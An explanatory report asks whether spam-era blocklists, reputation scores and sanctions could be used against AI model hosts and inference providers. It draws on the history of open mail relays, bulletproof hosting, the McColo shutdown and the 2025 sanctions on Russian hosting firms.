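# Reputation and blocklist enforcement against AI model hosts and compute providers

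## What would it mean to blocklist an AI host?

A blocklist is a published list of parties that others may refuse to deal with, either by choice or because a government orders them to. The best-known use is in email, where from 1997 the people who ran mail servers shared lists of machines that sent or passed on spam and refused mail from them. Open relays, carelessly configured mail servers that spammers exploited, became rare in the years that followed. Payment firms, networks, cloud companies and governments could in principle treat companies that store or run AI models the same way, but the grounds for blocking them are much less clear than they were with email.

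### Mail servers and their lists

To deliver an email, the sender's server usually connects to the recipient's server, which can read the connecting machine's IP address and accept or refuse the message. An open relay is a mail server that forwards mail to anyone without checking that the sender is one of its users. Spammers liked open relays because they could send vast quantities of mail through them anonymously, as HCL Software's *Understanding open relays* explains. Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations*, told makers of mail software to stop unauthorised relaying because spammers would "then have to operate in the open".

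Most of the lists that mail servers consult are DNSBLs, blocklists of internet addresses that a server queries automatically through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, traces them to two engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, who in 1997 began keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam. In Levine's example of a lookup, a machine at the address 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server. The server reverses the four numbers, appends the list's name, and looks up the result as it would a website's name. If the DNS has no such entry, the address is not on the list and the mail goes through. If there is an entry, the DNS returns a dummy address, by convention 127.0.0.2, often with a line of text giving the reason for the listing, and the server can reject the connection. Some operators divide a list by reason,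 with open relays in one part and machines infected with malware in another.

The publisher decides who goes on the list, and the enforcer, in this case the administrator of the receiving mail server, decides whether to act on it. The listed party wants something from the enforcer and may never have dealt with the publisher. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) states that a list without users blocks nothing, that its operator is expressing an opinion, and that the administrator who adopts it is responsible for the results. A listing doesn't always lead to a block, since many mail filters treat it as one factor in a score.

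More than 700 public DNSBLs were running when Lewis and Sergeant wrote, and their criteria varied widely. Lewis and Sergeant left operators free to choose any criteria, provided the operators published and followed them. They accepted even "spite listings", entries for people who had insulted the operator, if the operator disclosed the practice. But a list that claims to cover only open relays must contain nothing else. A false positive is a listing of a party that does not meet the list's own criteria. Collateral damage is harm to innocent users of a provider that belongs on the list, as when an operator lists a whole range of addresses because a few of them sent spam.

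The lists described so far are private, so each enforcer decides whether to use them and can stop at any time. A government order is legally binding, and an enforcer must follow it even if it disagrees with the listing. US measures against Chinese AI models work this way where they bind private companies. A reputation score is milder than either a private list or a government order. It is a published measure of how much abuse comes from a provider, usually adjusted for the provider's size, and readers decide for themselves how much abuse is unacceptable.

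### From developer to end user

More parties handle an AI model than an email. The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. A closed model stays on machines that the developer controls, and customers send requests to it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run it on suitable hardware. A closed model can later become open. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), planned to publish the weights on 27 July.

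The term "AI host" covers model hubs and inference providers. Model hubs, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, store and distribute model files. Inference providers run models on their own or rented machines and sell access to the outputs. Compute providers, which rent out the processors on which others train or run models, are not AI hosts. An agent operator deploys a model as an agent, an AI system that takes actions over the internet with little step-by-step human direction. The end user is the person who types the request or receives the result. Intermediaries are companies whose services hosts need, such as payment processors, networks, clouds and app stores.

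10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces one model along most of this chain. The developer, Mistral AI, published the weights of a mid-sized language model. Venice.ai, an inference provider, commissioned an outside specialist to make a version that almost never refuses a request. Other people repackaged that version 73 times on Hugging Face, mostly in compressed formats for ordinary computers, and 77 software projects on GitHub now build on it or on Venice's own service. Venice also sells access to mainstream models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an enforcer that refused to deal with the company would also cut off customers who use it for those models.

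An inference provider handles every request, so it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* makes this point about hosting services that let people run models directly on the service. A hub that only distributes files can moderate or delete them, but it does not see what happens after the download.

Deleting an open-weight model from a host does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month from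 Hugging Face. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still run, and their owners could still share them or retrain them to drop their refusals. Licences also offer little practical security once the weights are public, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models despite a licence prohibiting it.

Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed repackagings of such models. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackagings. One of those accounts and its 936 files are no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist. The counts are rough because an AI model sorted the entries and nobody checked the results by hand.

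A small model may have no host to blocklist. About 41% of the entries in that collection had between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that serving or retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Most people who want to use one will therefore need someone else's machines. Tse and colleagues argue that once the developer no longer controls access, distribution platforms and the companies that deploy the model are "the main remaining levers".

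The question is pressing now because open-weight models are gaining abilities that make misuse more serious. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government AI institutes, found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking but ahead of the previous open-weight leader, with safeguards that did not stop it from attempting attacks. The British institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, associates a run of critical software flaws in October 2026 with the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

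### What "noncompliant" could mean

An open relay was easy to define and easy to test, because anyone could try to send a message through a server and see whether it arrived.

The closest AI equivalent of an open mail relay is a machine that runs a model for any stranger who connects. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that the security firms SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 such machines in 130 countries, all running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. They lacked the guardrails and monitoring that commercial providers usually have. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity over 293 days of scanning. About half of the machines could execute code and contact other systems, so a stranger might be able to use them for more than generating text. A blocklist publisher could list these machines much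 as others once listed open relays, by checking whether they answer.

Companies that serve models on purpose are harder to judge. Heron, a hypothetical inference provider, operates in a country with no AI statute and sells access to forty open-weight models worldwide. Someone else removed the safeguards from two of them. Heron asks new customers only for a card number, but it reads its abuse mail and closes offending accounts within a day.

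If noncompliance means breaking a law, Heron probably stays off the list, because its home country has no AI law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the accompanying code of practice, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and Heron has modified nothing. A publisher who applied another country's laws could reach a different answer, so lists based on this definition could differ by jurisdiction. The answer may be uncertain even within one jurisdiction, because Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone alters an open-weight model for harmful ends after its release.

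A blocklist publisher could list Heron for failing to meet a voluntary standard. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones by risk, and would accept a yellow-zone release only if both the developer and the hosting platforms take precautions. They expect identity checks and usage monitoring to shift to the platforms and to the companies that deploy the model. Heron checks nobody's identity, but it never signed any standard either. If the publisher lists only companies that break their own promises, the list would leave out Heron but include more conscientious firms that signed and then fell short. Holding everyone to the standard would add many companies that have never heard of it.

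Heron would pass a test of whether hosts respond to abuse reports. People already judge web hosts in much the same way, and the worst offenders are bulletproof hosts, which knowingly serve abusers and ignore complaints. Because the test is based on conduct, the blocklist's publisher doesn't have to decide which models are too dangerous. But it depends on complaints, and the victim of a fraud or a break-in will seldom know which model was involved, let alone who ran it. Many owners of exposed Ollama machines would fail the test, quite possibly without ever having seen a complaint.

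The last candidate criterion is hosting models with safeguards removed. It would put Heron on the list for two of its forty models, along with Venice.ai and Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of such models. This list would be the easiest to start because many of the models' names mention the modification, but I suspect the criterion would be the hardest to defend.

Of the 1,643 GitHub projects that used such models, 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could be used legitimately or harmfully. Blocklisting Heron might also achieve little, because its customers could find the same two models elsewhere the same afternoon. This movement of blocked activity to another provider, name or country is called displacement.

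### Lists that exist in December 2026

No general blocklist of AI hosts appears to be operating as of early December 2026, though searches could have missed a small or private one. Several existing tools do part of what such a list would do.

Spamhaus publishes blocklists of internet addresses and domains involved in phishing, malware, spam and similar abuse. An AI host could presumably be listed for what its machines do on the network, but the model it serves is not one of the grounds for listing. Model hubs also do some screening. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), Hugging Face, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub let any user upload a model, and of the hubs in the comparison only Hugging Face runs comprehensive automated security scans. Those scans look for malicious code and leaked credentials in the files, so a model that will help with a cyberattack can easily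 pass them.

Some customers choose their hosts by name. Vercel's *Provider allowlist* describes a setting in a routing service that passes customers' requests to various inference providers. The setting restricts a whole team to providers the team has approved. The allowlist is private to one customer, so an excluded provider may never learn of it, and other customers don't exclude the provider in response.

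*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a more public system, with a signature that ties an AI response to a model and a provider, and a register for checking whether the company named on a service authorised the machine that answered. It is one person's draft, dated August 2026, and no working register exists yet.

*Is private inference real yet?* is the closest in form to a reputation list. It gives named inference providers public verdicts, each with its main reason. One configuration gets the lowest grade, Stage 0, because its operator kept a way to log in to the machines that handle customers' requests. However, the grades measure privacy, and a provider with a good grade cannot read what its customers send, so it would also have trouble noticing that a customer was planning an attack.

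## How did blocklists help to close the open mail relays?

### From Cyber Promotions to the relay lists

In the mid-1990s most mail servers were open relays, usually on purpose. RIPE, the forum of European network operators, explains that relaying made email robust, because a message held up by one badly configured machine could still get through via another. The domain name system and better connections later made this unnecessary, but mail programs continued to relay messages for anyone.

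Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013) traces the abuse of relays to Cyber Promotions, which around 1997 became the first company to spam on a massive scale. It first sent spam from its own servers, but administrators around the world soon refused mail from them. Cyber Promotions then sent its advertisements through other companies' servers, many thousands of messages at a time, and kept switching servers so that nobody could block them in advance. Blocking had thus displaced the spam onto servers that also carried ordinary business mail, and recipients could no longer refuse one without refusing the other.

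The relay's owner bore much of the burden of sending spam. A spammer could send the relay a single message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would make and deliver the copies. The resulting traffic often filled the owner's internet connection, and administrators spent hours cleaning up afterwards.

Vixie and Rand's Realtime Blackhole List (RBL) began as a feed for routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. In September 1997, Bush told fellow network operators that the feed was moving from prototype towards production and urged them to adopt it and pass it on (*BGP blackholing spam*, 1997). A router that used the feed discarded all traffic addressed to a listed machine, according to a configuration guide from Packet Clearing House. The spammer's request to open a connection still arrived, but the reply never got back, so no mail could follow. Vixie and Rand founded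 the company that ran the RBL, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS).

MAPS was cautious about whom it listed, and Vixie (2000) thought this caution had prompted others to start more aggressive lists. The best known was ORBS, which Alan Brown ran from New Zealand. ORBS searched for open relays and probed servers that had never sent spam. AboveNet, a network upstream of ORBS, blocked it for scanning AboveNet's customers. Two AboveNet executives also owned MAPS, and Vixie believed the block would have surprised nobody if they hadn't. ORBS later collapsed under legal challenges.

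In May 1999, Al Iverson, a mail administrator, announced a gentler alternative, the Radparker Relay Spam Stopper. He tested a server only after it had sent spam, kept a copy of the spam as evidence, and removed any listing on request. He refused to retest relays every few weeks because that would "simply inflame the relay operator". Some administrators resented testing so much that they blocked the tester, or set their servers to relay for the tester alone. MAPS took over Iverson's list later that year and renamed it the RSS.

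Danish volunteers started the Open Relay Database (ORDB), the last of the big relay lists, in 2001. Its website let visitors submit a server for testing, look up an address or request a removal (ORDB, 2006).

### One listing from start to finish

Suppose a small engineering firm runs a mail server that nobody has maintained since it was installed years ago. A spammer finds that the server relays mail for anyone and sends a few hundred thousand advertisements through it overnight. One of them reaches a mailbox that a blocklist operator keeps as a trap.

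The operator's software notes which server delivered the message and tries to relay a test message through it. If the test message arrives, the operator adds the server's address to the DNSBL.

From then on, every mail server that queries the list refuses the firm's mail, including quotations and invoices. In May 2002 a mail operator wrote in *anybody else been spammed by "no-ip.com" yet?* that an abused relay "gets blacklisted pretty quickly". Even when the operator's servers rejected every message, a couple of busy relays could still overload them.

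Messages from the firm's employees now bounce, often with a line of text naming the list. The employees complain to whoever looks after the server. That person upgrades the software or changes a setting, then asks the list operator to remove the address. The operator doesn't have to find the right person at the firm or persuade anybody, because the employees do both.

According to Iverson's announcement, the list had been up for about three days and held 123 relays. About ten administrators had already written to say that they had repaired their servers. These relays were harder than most to get fixed, because Iverson concentrated on servers outside the United States and on American ones that seemed to have nobody in charge.

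Iverson later recalled that the list protected over 350,000 mailboxes at its peak, and its users included the regional telephone company US West. That was a small part of the world's email even then, but it was enough that Iverson's employer, which hosted the list, got angry phone calls from people who could not work out why their mail had bounced. The calls were one reason he handed the project to MAPS.

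### How many relays closed?

The best measurements come from five surveys of mail servers by Paul Hoffman, director of the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association. Before he announced the first results in *IMC Update for February, 1998* (Hoffman, 1998), estimates were anecdotal and varied widely.

In *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, Hoffman (2002) describes how he took the addresses of everyone on the consortium's mailing lists, found the main incoming mail server for each domain, and drew a new random sample of 500 servers each time. His program then tried to send a message through each server from one outsider to another.

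| Survey | Delivered the outsider's message | Refused after seeing the recipient's address |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 51.8% | 36.4% |
| July 1998 | 36.4% | 52.0% |
| July 1999 | 17.6% | 71.0% |
| January 2001 | 6.4% | 81.4% |
| August 2002 | 0.4% | 90.8% |

Most of the remaining servers did not respond. A few accepted the message but did not deliver it. In August 2002, for example, sixteen servers accepted the message and two delivered it, and Hoffman counted only those two as open.

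Spamhaus gives a less encouraging account of the same period, in which the number of active open relays grew through 2001, levelled off at between 200,000 and 250,000 in 2002, and only then began to fall. The blocklists were about the same size. In *Are open relays on the decline?*, wayne (2003) put ORDB at around 200,000 entries, and a message that Vixie (2003) answered that April put another list, NJABL, at 255,000 relays.

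Both accounts can be true because Hoffman measured a share of one kind of server, while Spamhaus counted relays of every kind. If 0.4% of all mail servers had been open, 225,000 relays would imply 56 million mail servers, an implausible number for 2002. Two open relays in a sample of 500 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, but even that rate would imply 16 million servers. Most of the relays must have been machines that Hoffman's sample excluded or rarely included.

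After the first survey, Piet Beertema (1998) wrote in a reply to *IMC Update for February, 1998* that even domains whose main mail server was closed had many more workstations that relayed for anyone. Hoffman never tested those. He also drew his sample from subscribers to mailing lists about internet mail, whose servers probably had more attentive administrators than most. As the internet grew, new companies kept connecting badly configured machines. The surveys therefore show that relaying stopped being normal at established organisations, while many neglected machines stayed open for longer.

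### Lists, defaults and notices

Relays also closed because mail software changed. On 19 May 1998 the makers of Sendmail, then the most widely used mail server program, released a version that did not relay mail for outsiders unless the administrator enabled it. O'Reilly's *Relaying* confirms that earlier versions relayed for anyone by default. Sendmail's *8.9.0 Release Notes* (1998) also describe a new option to reject mail from any machine on the RBL. An administrator who installed the upgrade closed a relay and could also start enforcing a blocklist, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the blocklists from that of the new default.

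The dates give a little evidence of what closed the relays. Two-thirds of the fall in Hoffman's figures, from 51.8% to 17.6%, came before August 1999, when Iverson's list was about two months old and ORDB was still two years away. The RBL, ORBS and the new Sendmail may all have contributed to that early fall, although the new Sendmail had been out for only about two months when Hoffman ran his second survey. Some administrators needed no outside pressure. In May 2001, Vixie quoted and answered a message whose writer recalled that "the clueful were already closing their relays" before MAPS began.

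The evidence that blocklists helped is stronger for the neglected machines that remained. According to wayne, ORDB's list stayed near 200,000 entries for a year and then started to shrink, although hundreds or even thousands of new sites were added every day. Even at 300 new entries a day, over 100,000 entries must have left the list in that year. Some of those machines may have gone offline or changed address, but many administrators must have fixed their servers and asked for removal. The evidence lacks a comparison with similar relays that nobody listed.

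A later clean-up, which relied on notification and patching, comes closer to offering one. Computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), and many NTP servers used to answer a diagnostic command called monlist with the addresses of up to 600 recent users. An attacker could send this short command with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the server would send its much longer answer to the victim. Thousands of servers sending these answers at once could knock the victim offline.

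Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues, in *Exit from Hell*, found 1.65 million such servers in December 2013. They helped prepare public advisories on how to fix the problem and sent lists of vulnerable addresses to contacts at hundreds of large internet providers. By late February 2014, 126,080 servers still answered the command, a drop of 92.4%.

Kührer and colleagues also tracked a wider group of NTP servers that answered a less dangerous command. The advisories covered the whole group, but the address lists included only the servers that answered monlist. Excluding those servers, the total fell from about 5.7 million to 4.7 million, or 18%. Telling people about their own machines seems to have worked far better than publishing general advice, though the monlist servers were also more dangerous.

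Personal contacts also mattered. Only 2.6% of the vulnerable American servers remained at the end, compared with 47.9% in Taiwan, where Kührer and colleagues knew fewer people. In 73 networks, more than a hundred vulnerable servers disappeared at once and none came back. The providers there had probably filtered the traffic without waiting for each server's owner to act.

Kührer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their notices caused the decline. *Taming the 800 Pound Gorilla*, by Czyz, Kallitsis and colleagues, reports a similar decline and offers another explanation, that the attacks were hurting the operators' own networks. At Merit, a regional network in Michigan, the attacks added over 2% to total traffic and raised the cost of carrying it.

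Czyz and colleagues also looked at open DNS resolvers, which attackers can misuse in much the same way. The people who publicised the NTP problem had been publicising this one for about a year, but the number of open resolvers, which peaked at 33.9 million, had barely fallen. Many open resolvers are home routers, which are much harder to update or replace than professionally run servers, so their owners can't easily act on a notice.

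### Where the spam went

Closing the relays didn't solve the spam problem. Hoffman noted in 2002 that the amount of spam reaching a typical user had gone up significantly during the 18 months in which open relays fell from 6.4% to under 1% of his sample. He concluded that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of relays, but that goes too far, because nobody knows how much spam there would have been if the relays had stayed open.

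Lindberg had warned in his 1999 recommendations, published by the internet standards body IETF, that rules against relaying would not be enough to stop spam even if 99% of mail servers adopted them.

Lindberg had hoped to force spammers into the open, but they found other machines to hide behind. By Spamhaus's account, they moved in 2003 to open proxies, which pass on internet traffic of any kind for strangers, and then to home computers infected with viruses. NJABL already listed 170,000 open proxies in April of that year. Blocklisting an infected home computer is less likely to get it fixed than blocklisting a relay. The owner may send no mail directly from the computer and so may never notice a refusal, and most owners would not know how to remove the infection.

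By 2006, the relay lists had few open relays left to block. *ORDB is shutting down* (2006) includes a message from an operator who ran a private automated blocklist and found only a few open relays per thousand entries, "sometimes even much less". ORDB closed that December. The Associated Press's *Open Relay Database Ceases As Spammers Evolve* (2006) credits ORDB's success and the new software defaults for making relays a smaller threat. ORDB's volunteers had considered listing infected computers too, but decided it would be a lot of work for little benefit because Spamhaus and others already covered them.

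ORDB still held about 225,000 entries when it shut down. That figure is a poor guide to how many relays spammers were using, because updates had "slowed to a crawl", as Broersma (2006) reported in *Spam project pulls plug*. A closed relay could stay listed if nobody asked for its removal.

Some open relays came back. Spamhaus added about 4,000 to its main list in 2012 and 2013, and spammers were finding at least 10 to 20 new ones a day. Many of the owners had put a security appliance in front of a properly configured mail server, and the appliance passed on mail from outside without checking its destination. The server treated the appliance as a trusted machine on its own network and relayed whatever it received from it. Old software was rarely the cause this time. Spamhaus, which was finding these relays by hand, called the closure of the specialist lists "perhaps premature".

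Something similar happened after the NTP clean-up. Czyz and colleagues found that the average remaining server sent about ten times as many packets to victims as before, which partly offset the fall in the number of servers.

### When does it pay to comply?

When a recipient refuses a sender's mail, the sender must decide whether to change. Serjantov and Clayton's *Modelling Incentives for Email Blocking Strategies* examines the recipient's choice. In the model, an internet provider should accept mail from another provider if the benefit of being able to write to that provider's customers at least equals the cost of the spam those customers send. The model leaves out the benefit of receiving mail, because users seldom learn that a message never arrived and rarely blame their own provider when they do. Refusing mail therefore caused the recipient little trouble, and the sender bore most of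 the inconvenience.

The listed party faces a different comparison. It should comply when

*r* × *V* > *C* + *A*

where *r* is the share of its traffic that others refuse, *V* is the value of all that traffic over some period, *C* is the cost of complying, and *A* is the income from abuse that it would give up over the same period.

Suppose the engineering firm's outgoing mail is worth $5,000 a month, and recipients who use the list account for 4% of that. The listing then costs the firm $200 a month. Suppose also that closing the relay takes an afternoon of the administrator's time, at a cost of $150. The firm earns nothing from the spam, so the repair saves more than it costs within the first month. Over a full year, it would pay for itself even if only 0.25% of the mail bounced.

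Suppose the server is so old that the firm would have to replace it for $3,000. The listing costs $2,400 over a year, so a manager who looks only one year ahead will leave the relay open. But suppose the spam also costs the firm $100 a month in lost capacity and cleanup. *A* is then minus $1,200 for the year, which lowers the right-hand side to $1,800. That is less than the $2,400 cost of the listing, so replacing the server pays.

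The same inequality shows how the causes worked together. A safer default in the next version of Sendmail brought *C* close to zero for anyone who was going to upgrade anyway, and wider use of a list raised *r*. When *C* is small and the abuse already hurts the owner, as with many NTP servers, the owner gains by fixing the problem and only needs to know about it, so a notice is enough even if *r* is zero. A DNSBL listing was both a penalty and a notice, and some of the administrators who wrote to Iverson may have needed only the notice.

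How large *r* can get depends on who adopts the list. Serjantov and Clayton examined four weeks of outgoing mail from Demon Internet, a large British provider, in early 2005. Four destinations received about a fifth of the mail. The largest was MessageLabs, a company that filtered mail for many other organisations. It received only about 6% of the mail, but 43% of the customers in the data had written to an address whose mail it filtered, so a decision by MessageLabs to block Demon could have upset all of those customers. But 2,601 sites each received mail from more than a hundred Demon customers, so Demon couldn't protect itself just by maintaining good relations with a few big companies.

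A publisher can also lower *r* by being too aggressive. In 2000, Vixie agreed with a correspondent that a list that went too far would never be used widely enough to matter, and said MAPS had narrowly avoided this several times in its early days.

How much a block matters to a provider depends partly on whose mail it stops. Serjantov and Clayton heard about a large American provider that never closed spammers' accounts. Other networks blocked many of its mail servers, and its customers could not get their mail through. The company changed its policy only when a block covered its corporate mail server and its executives could no longer send email.

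For Heron, the hypothetical inference provider, the equivalent of refused mail might be losing card payments or rented processors. Deleting its two altered models would take a few minutes, so almost the whole cost of complying would be the revenue from customers who left as a result. If those customers brought in 3% of Heron's revenue, even a modest refusal by a payment company could be enough to make it comply. If they brought in half, Heron would have good reason to look for another payment company before deleting the models.

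## What happens when the blocked host profits from the abuse?

The engineering firm earned nothing from the spam that passed through its relay. Bulletproof hosts charge for tolerating abuse, and one that acted on every complaint would lose most of its customers. When other companies refuse to deal with such a host, it tends to look for new suppliers, new addresses or a new name.

### How bulletproof hosting works

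The first bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) studies a late example, which occupied a former NATO bunker in Germany from 2013 and offered to host anything except child pornography and material related to terrorism. A host like this keeps its customers in its own address ranges, so a network that blocks those ranges cuts off few innocent users. The host also needs other networks to carry its traffic, and many such hosts keep changing carriers as one after another drops them. But routing records show that CyberBunker kept the same carriers from June 2013 until September 2019, when 600 police officers seized the bunker.

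Newer bulletproof hosts rent servers from ordinary hosting companies and resell them. The abuse then comes from a legitimate company's addresses, mixed in with its other customers' traffic, and barely affects the company's reputation score.

The best inside view of this business comes from MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues) analysed its seized database, which covered more than seven years of orders, payments and complaints. MaxiDed was registered in Dominica and had no network or internet addresses of its own. On its marketplace, fourteen outside merchants listed servers belonging to legitimate hosting companies, often copying the listings straight from those companies' public auction pages. Each listing showed which kinds of abuse were allowed, such as sharing pirated films, running a fake pharmacy or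 scanning other people's networks for weaknesses. Buyers paid MaxiDed in advance and never learned that a merchant was involved. MaxiDed kept 20%, and the merchant rented the server from the hosting company.

If complaints piled up, the hosting company might cut the server off. In one exchange, a customer reported a dead server, and MaxiDed's staff gave it a new address. The customer then admitted running attack software on it, and the staff reinstalled the operating system. Another customer had to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get a suspended server back. MaxiDed gave no refunds, so customers limited their losses by renting for short periods. Those with the riskiest uses typically paid for a month at a time and lost a median of six days if the server was cut off early. Complaints ended no more than about 23% of rentals early in any category of abuse.

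MaxiDed's merchants used 394 hosting companies. Fifteen supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold on MaxiDed, and 57 supplied 80%. Noroozian and colleagues checked the public ownership records for a sample of servers at 22 of the more reputable companies. Only 24% of the records showed that the hosting company had passed the address on to someone else, and none mentioned MaxiDed. Blocklists also flagged few of the 15,494 host names on MaxiDed's servers. In 2017, Spamhaus' domain list flagged 644, far more than any other list in the comparison. Some of the unlisted names were presumably harmless, but two-thirds of MaxiDed's customers had bought at least one server that explicitly allowed abuse.

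MaxiDed was not very profitable. Abuse-tolerant servers cost only 40–54% more than comparable ordinary ones, and over the whole period MaxiDed took in $3.4 million and made about $280,000 before paying for staff and offices. A 9% increase in its recorded costs would have eliminated the profit. Noroozian and colleagues therefore suggest raising such hosts' costs where nobody can shut them down. However, MaxiDed's owners also ran a file-sharing service, DepFile, on servers rented through the marketplace, and never paid the bill of about $400,000. DepFile made $4.4 million. Owners in this position might keep an unprofitable host running to support their other business.

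A host that controls its own address block can evade some blocklists without moving its servers. Regional registries record who holds each block, and networks identify one another by number. The host can set up a shell company, transfer the block to it and announce the same addresses under a new network number. Blocklists that use the old company name or network number will then miss the host, but lists of the addresses themselves will still work until it leases new ones.

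Listing addresses only for email also leaves them usable for other kinds of abuse. In a discussion among network operators in August 2026, Suresh Ramasubramanian remarked that owners of address space on a mail blocklist put it to other uses, such as controlling attacks or hosting illegal content. Jeroen (2026) replied that this was why Spamhaus publishes DROP, a short list of the worst address ranges, with which networks are advised to exchange no traffic.

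A host can also register its company in one country, keep its staff in another and rent servers in a third. A permissive country protects the staff from arrest, but the servers are often in countries with good internet connections and active police forces, such as the Netherlands.

### The disconnection of McColo

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of six large botnets. A botnet is a group of infected computers, and these controllers told the computers what spam to send. Spamhaus had been warning about McColo for several years. The *Washington Post* then showed its own findings to McColo's two network providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and both withdrew their services. McColo went offline on 11 November 2008, and the infected computers stopped receiving orders.

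*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of incoming mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply after the McColo shutdown, while legitimate mail held steady. Google, which filtered mail for businesses, measured a 70% drop in spam (Google, 2009).

The apparent drop in spam depended on how a mail system filtered it. Some of the British provider's customers had been rejecting up to 900,000 messages a day to addresses that did not exist, and that number fell to about 50,000. Spam from blocklisted addresses fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. McColo's botnets had evidently sent a lot of the spam that blocklists were already catching, so users of systems that relied only on blocklists saw less improvement in their inboxes.

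The improvement lasted about four months. By January 2009, spam had grown 156% since November, which would put it at roughly three-quarters of its old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that it was fully back by the second half of March. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found reductions in 87% of the regions that sent spam, but the number of known spam sources kept rising. Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets and running them below capacity to avoid drawing attention to their new hosts.

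Later disconnections had less effect. Spam recovered in less than a month after the host 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after Real Host was disconnected, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Spammers may have learned from McColo to keep spare botnet controllers elsewhere. McColo's closure also affected more botnets. According to Spamhaus (2009), it hit the top five or six spam botnets at once, while the 3FN shutdown mainly hit one family, Cutwail. By 9 June 2009, one version of Cutwail was back to about a quarter of its former volume, apparently through new controllers at other providers.

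Security groups and governments then went after the botnets directly and crippled several large ones. But spam in the first quarter of 2010 was still 6% higher than a year earlier. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought or rented another.

### The sanctions of 2025

McColo's carriers cut it off by choice. Sanctions are compulsory, but only for companies within reach of the governments that impose them. American sanctions freeze a target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. A network operator in another country can keep carrying the host's traffic unless its own government also imposes sanctions or the operator fears American penalties.

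On 11 February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had leased internet addresses to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and LockBit had extracted more than $120 million (Associated Press, 2025). The American order also named two Russian administrators, Alexander Mishin and Aleksandr Bolshakov (Willkie, *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions*, 2025). Britain listed the company's British front, XHOST Internet Solutions. Zservers had servers in the United States, Russia, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Finland (ForkLog, 2025), and Dutch police took 127 of them offline in Amsterdam that month. There appears to be no public account of what happened to the rest of its address space.

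**Stark Industries** was incorporated two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned the company and the two brothers behind it, Iurie and Ivan Neculiti. News of the sanctions leaked, and the security firm Recorded Future found that Stark's operators had started moving address space to a related company before the announcement. By late June, the business was trading as THE.Hosting through a Dutch company, WorkTitans. Dutch financial investigators raided the operation on 22 May 2026, according to *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough*, an account of the case by the domain company NameOcean.

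The United States sanctioned the Russian company Aeza Group and its leaders on 1 July 2025 for hosting ransomware, password-stealing software and an online drug market. Russian police had already arrested its chief executive over the drug market. Within weeks of the sanctions, Aeza began moving its addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore that November, so the new name had protected the addresses for about four months.

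Media Land was based in St Petersburg but also had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. On 19 November 2025 the United States sanctioned the company, its sister company ML Cloud, two subsidiaries and three people, including the owner, Alexander Volosovik. Britain joined all of these sanctions and Australia joined some, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*. The European Union followed on 13 July 2026. The next day American prosecutors unsealed an indictment, which alleges that criminals using the two companies' services targeted 42 victims in 21 states.

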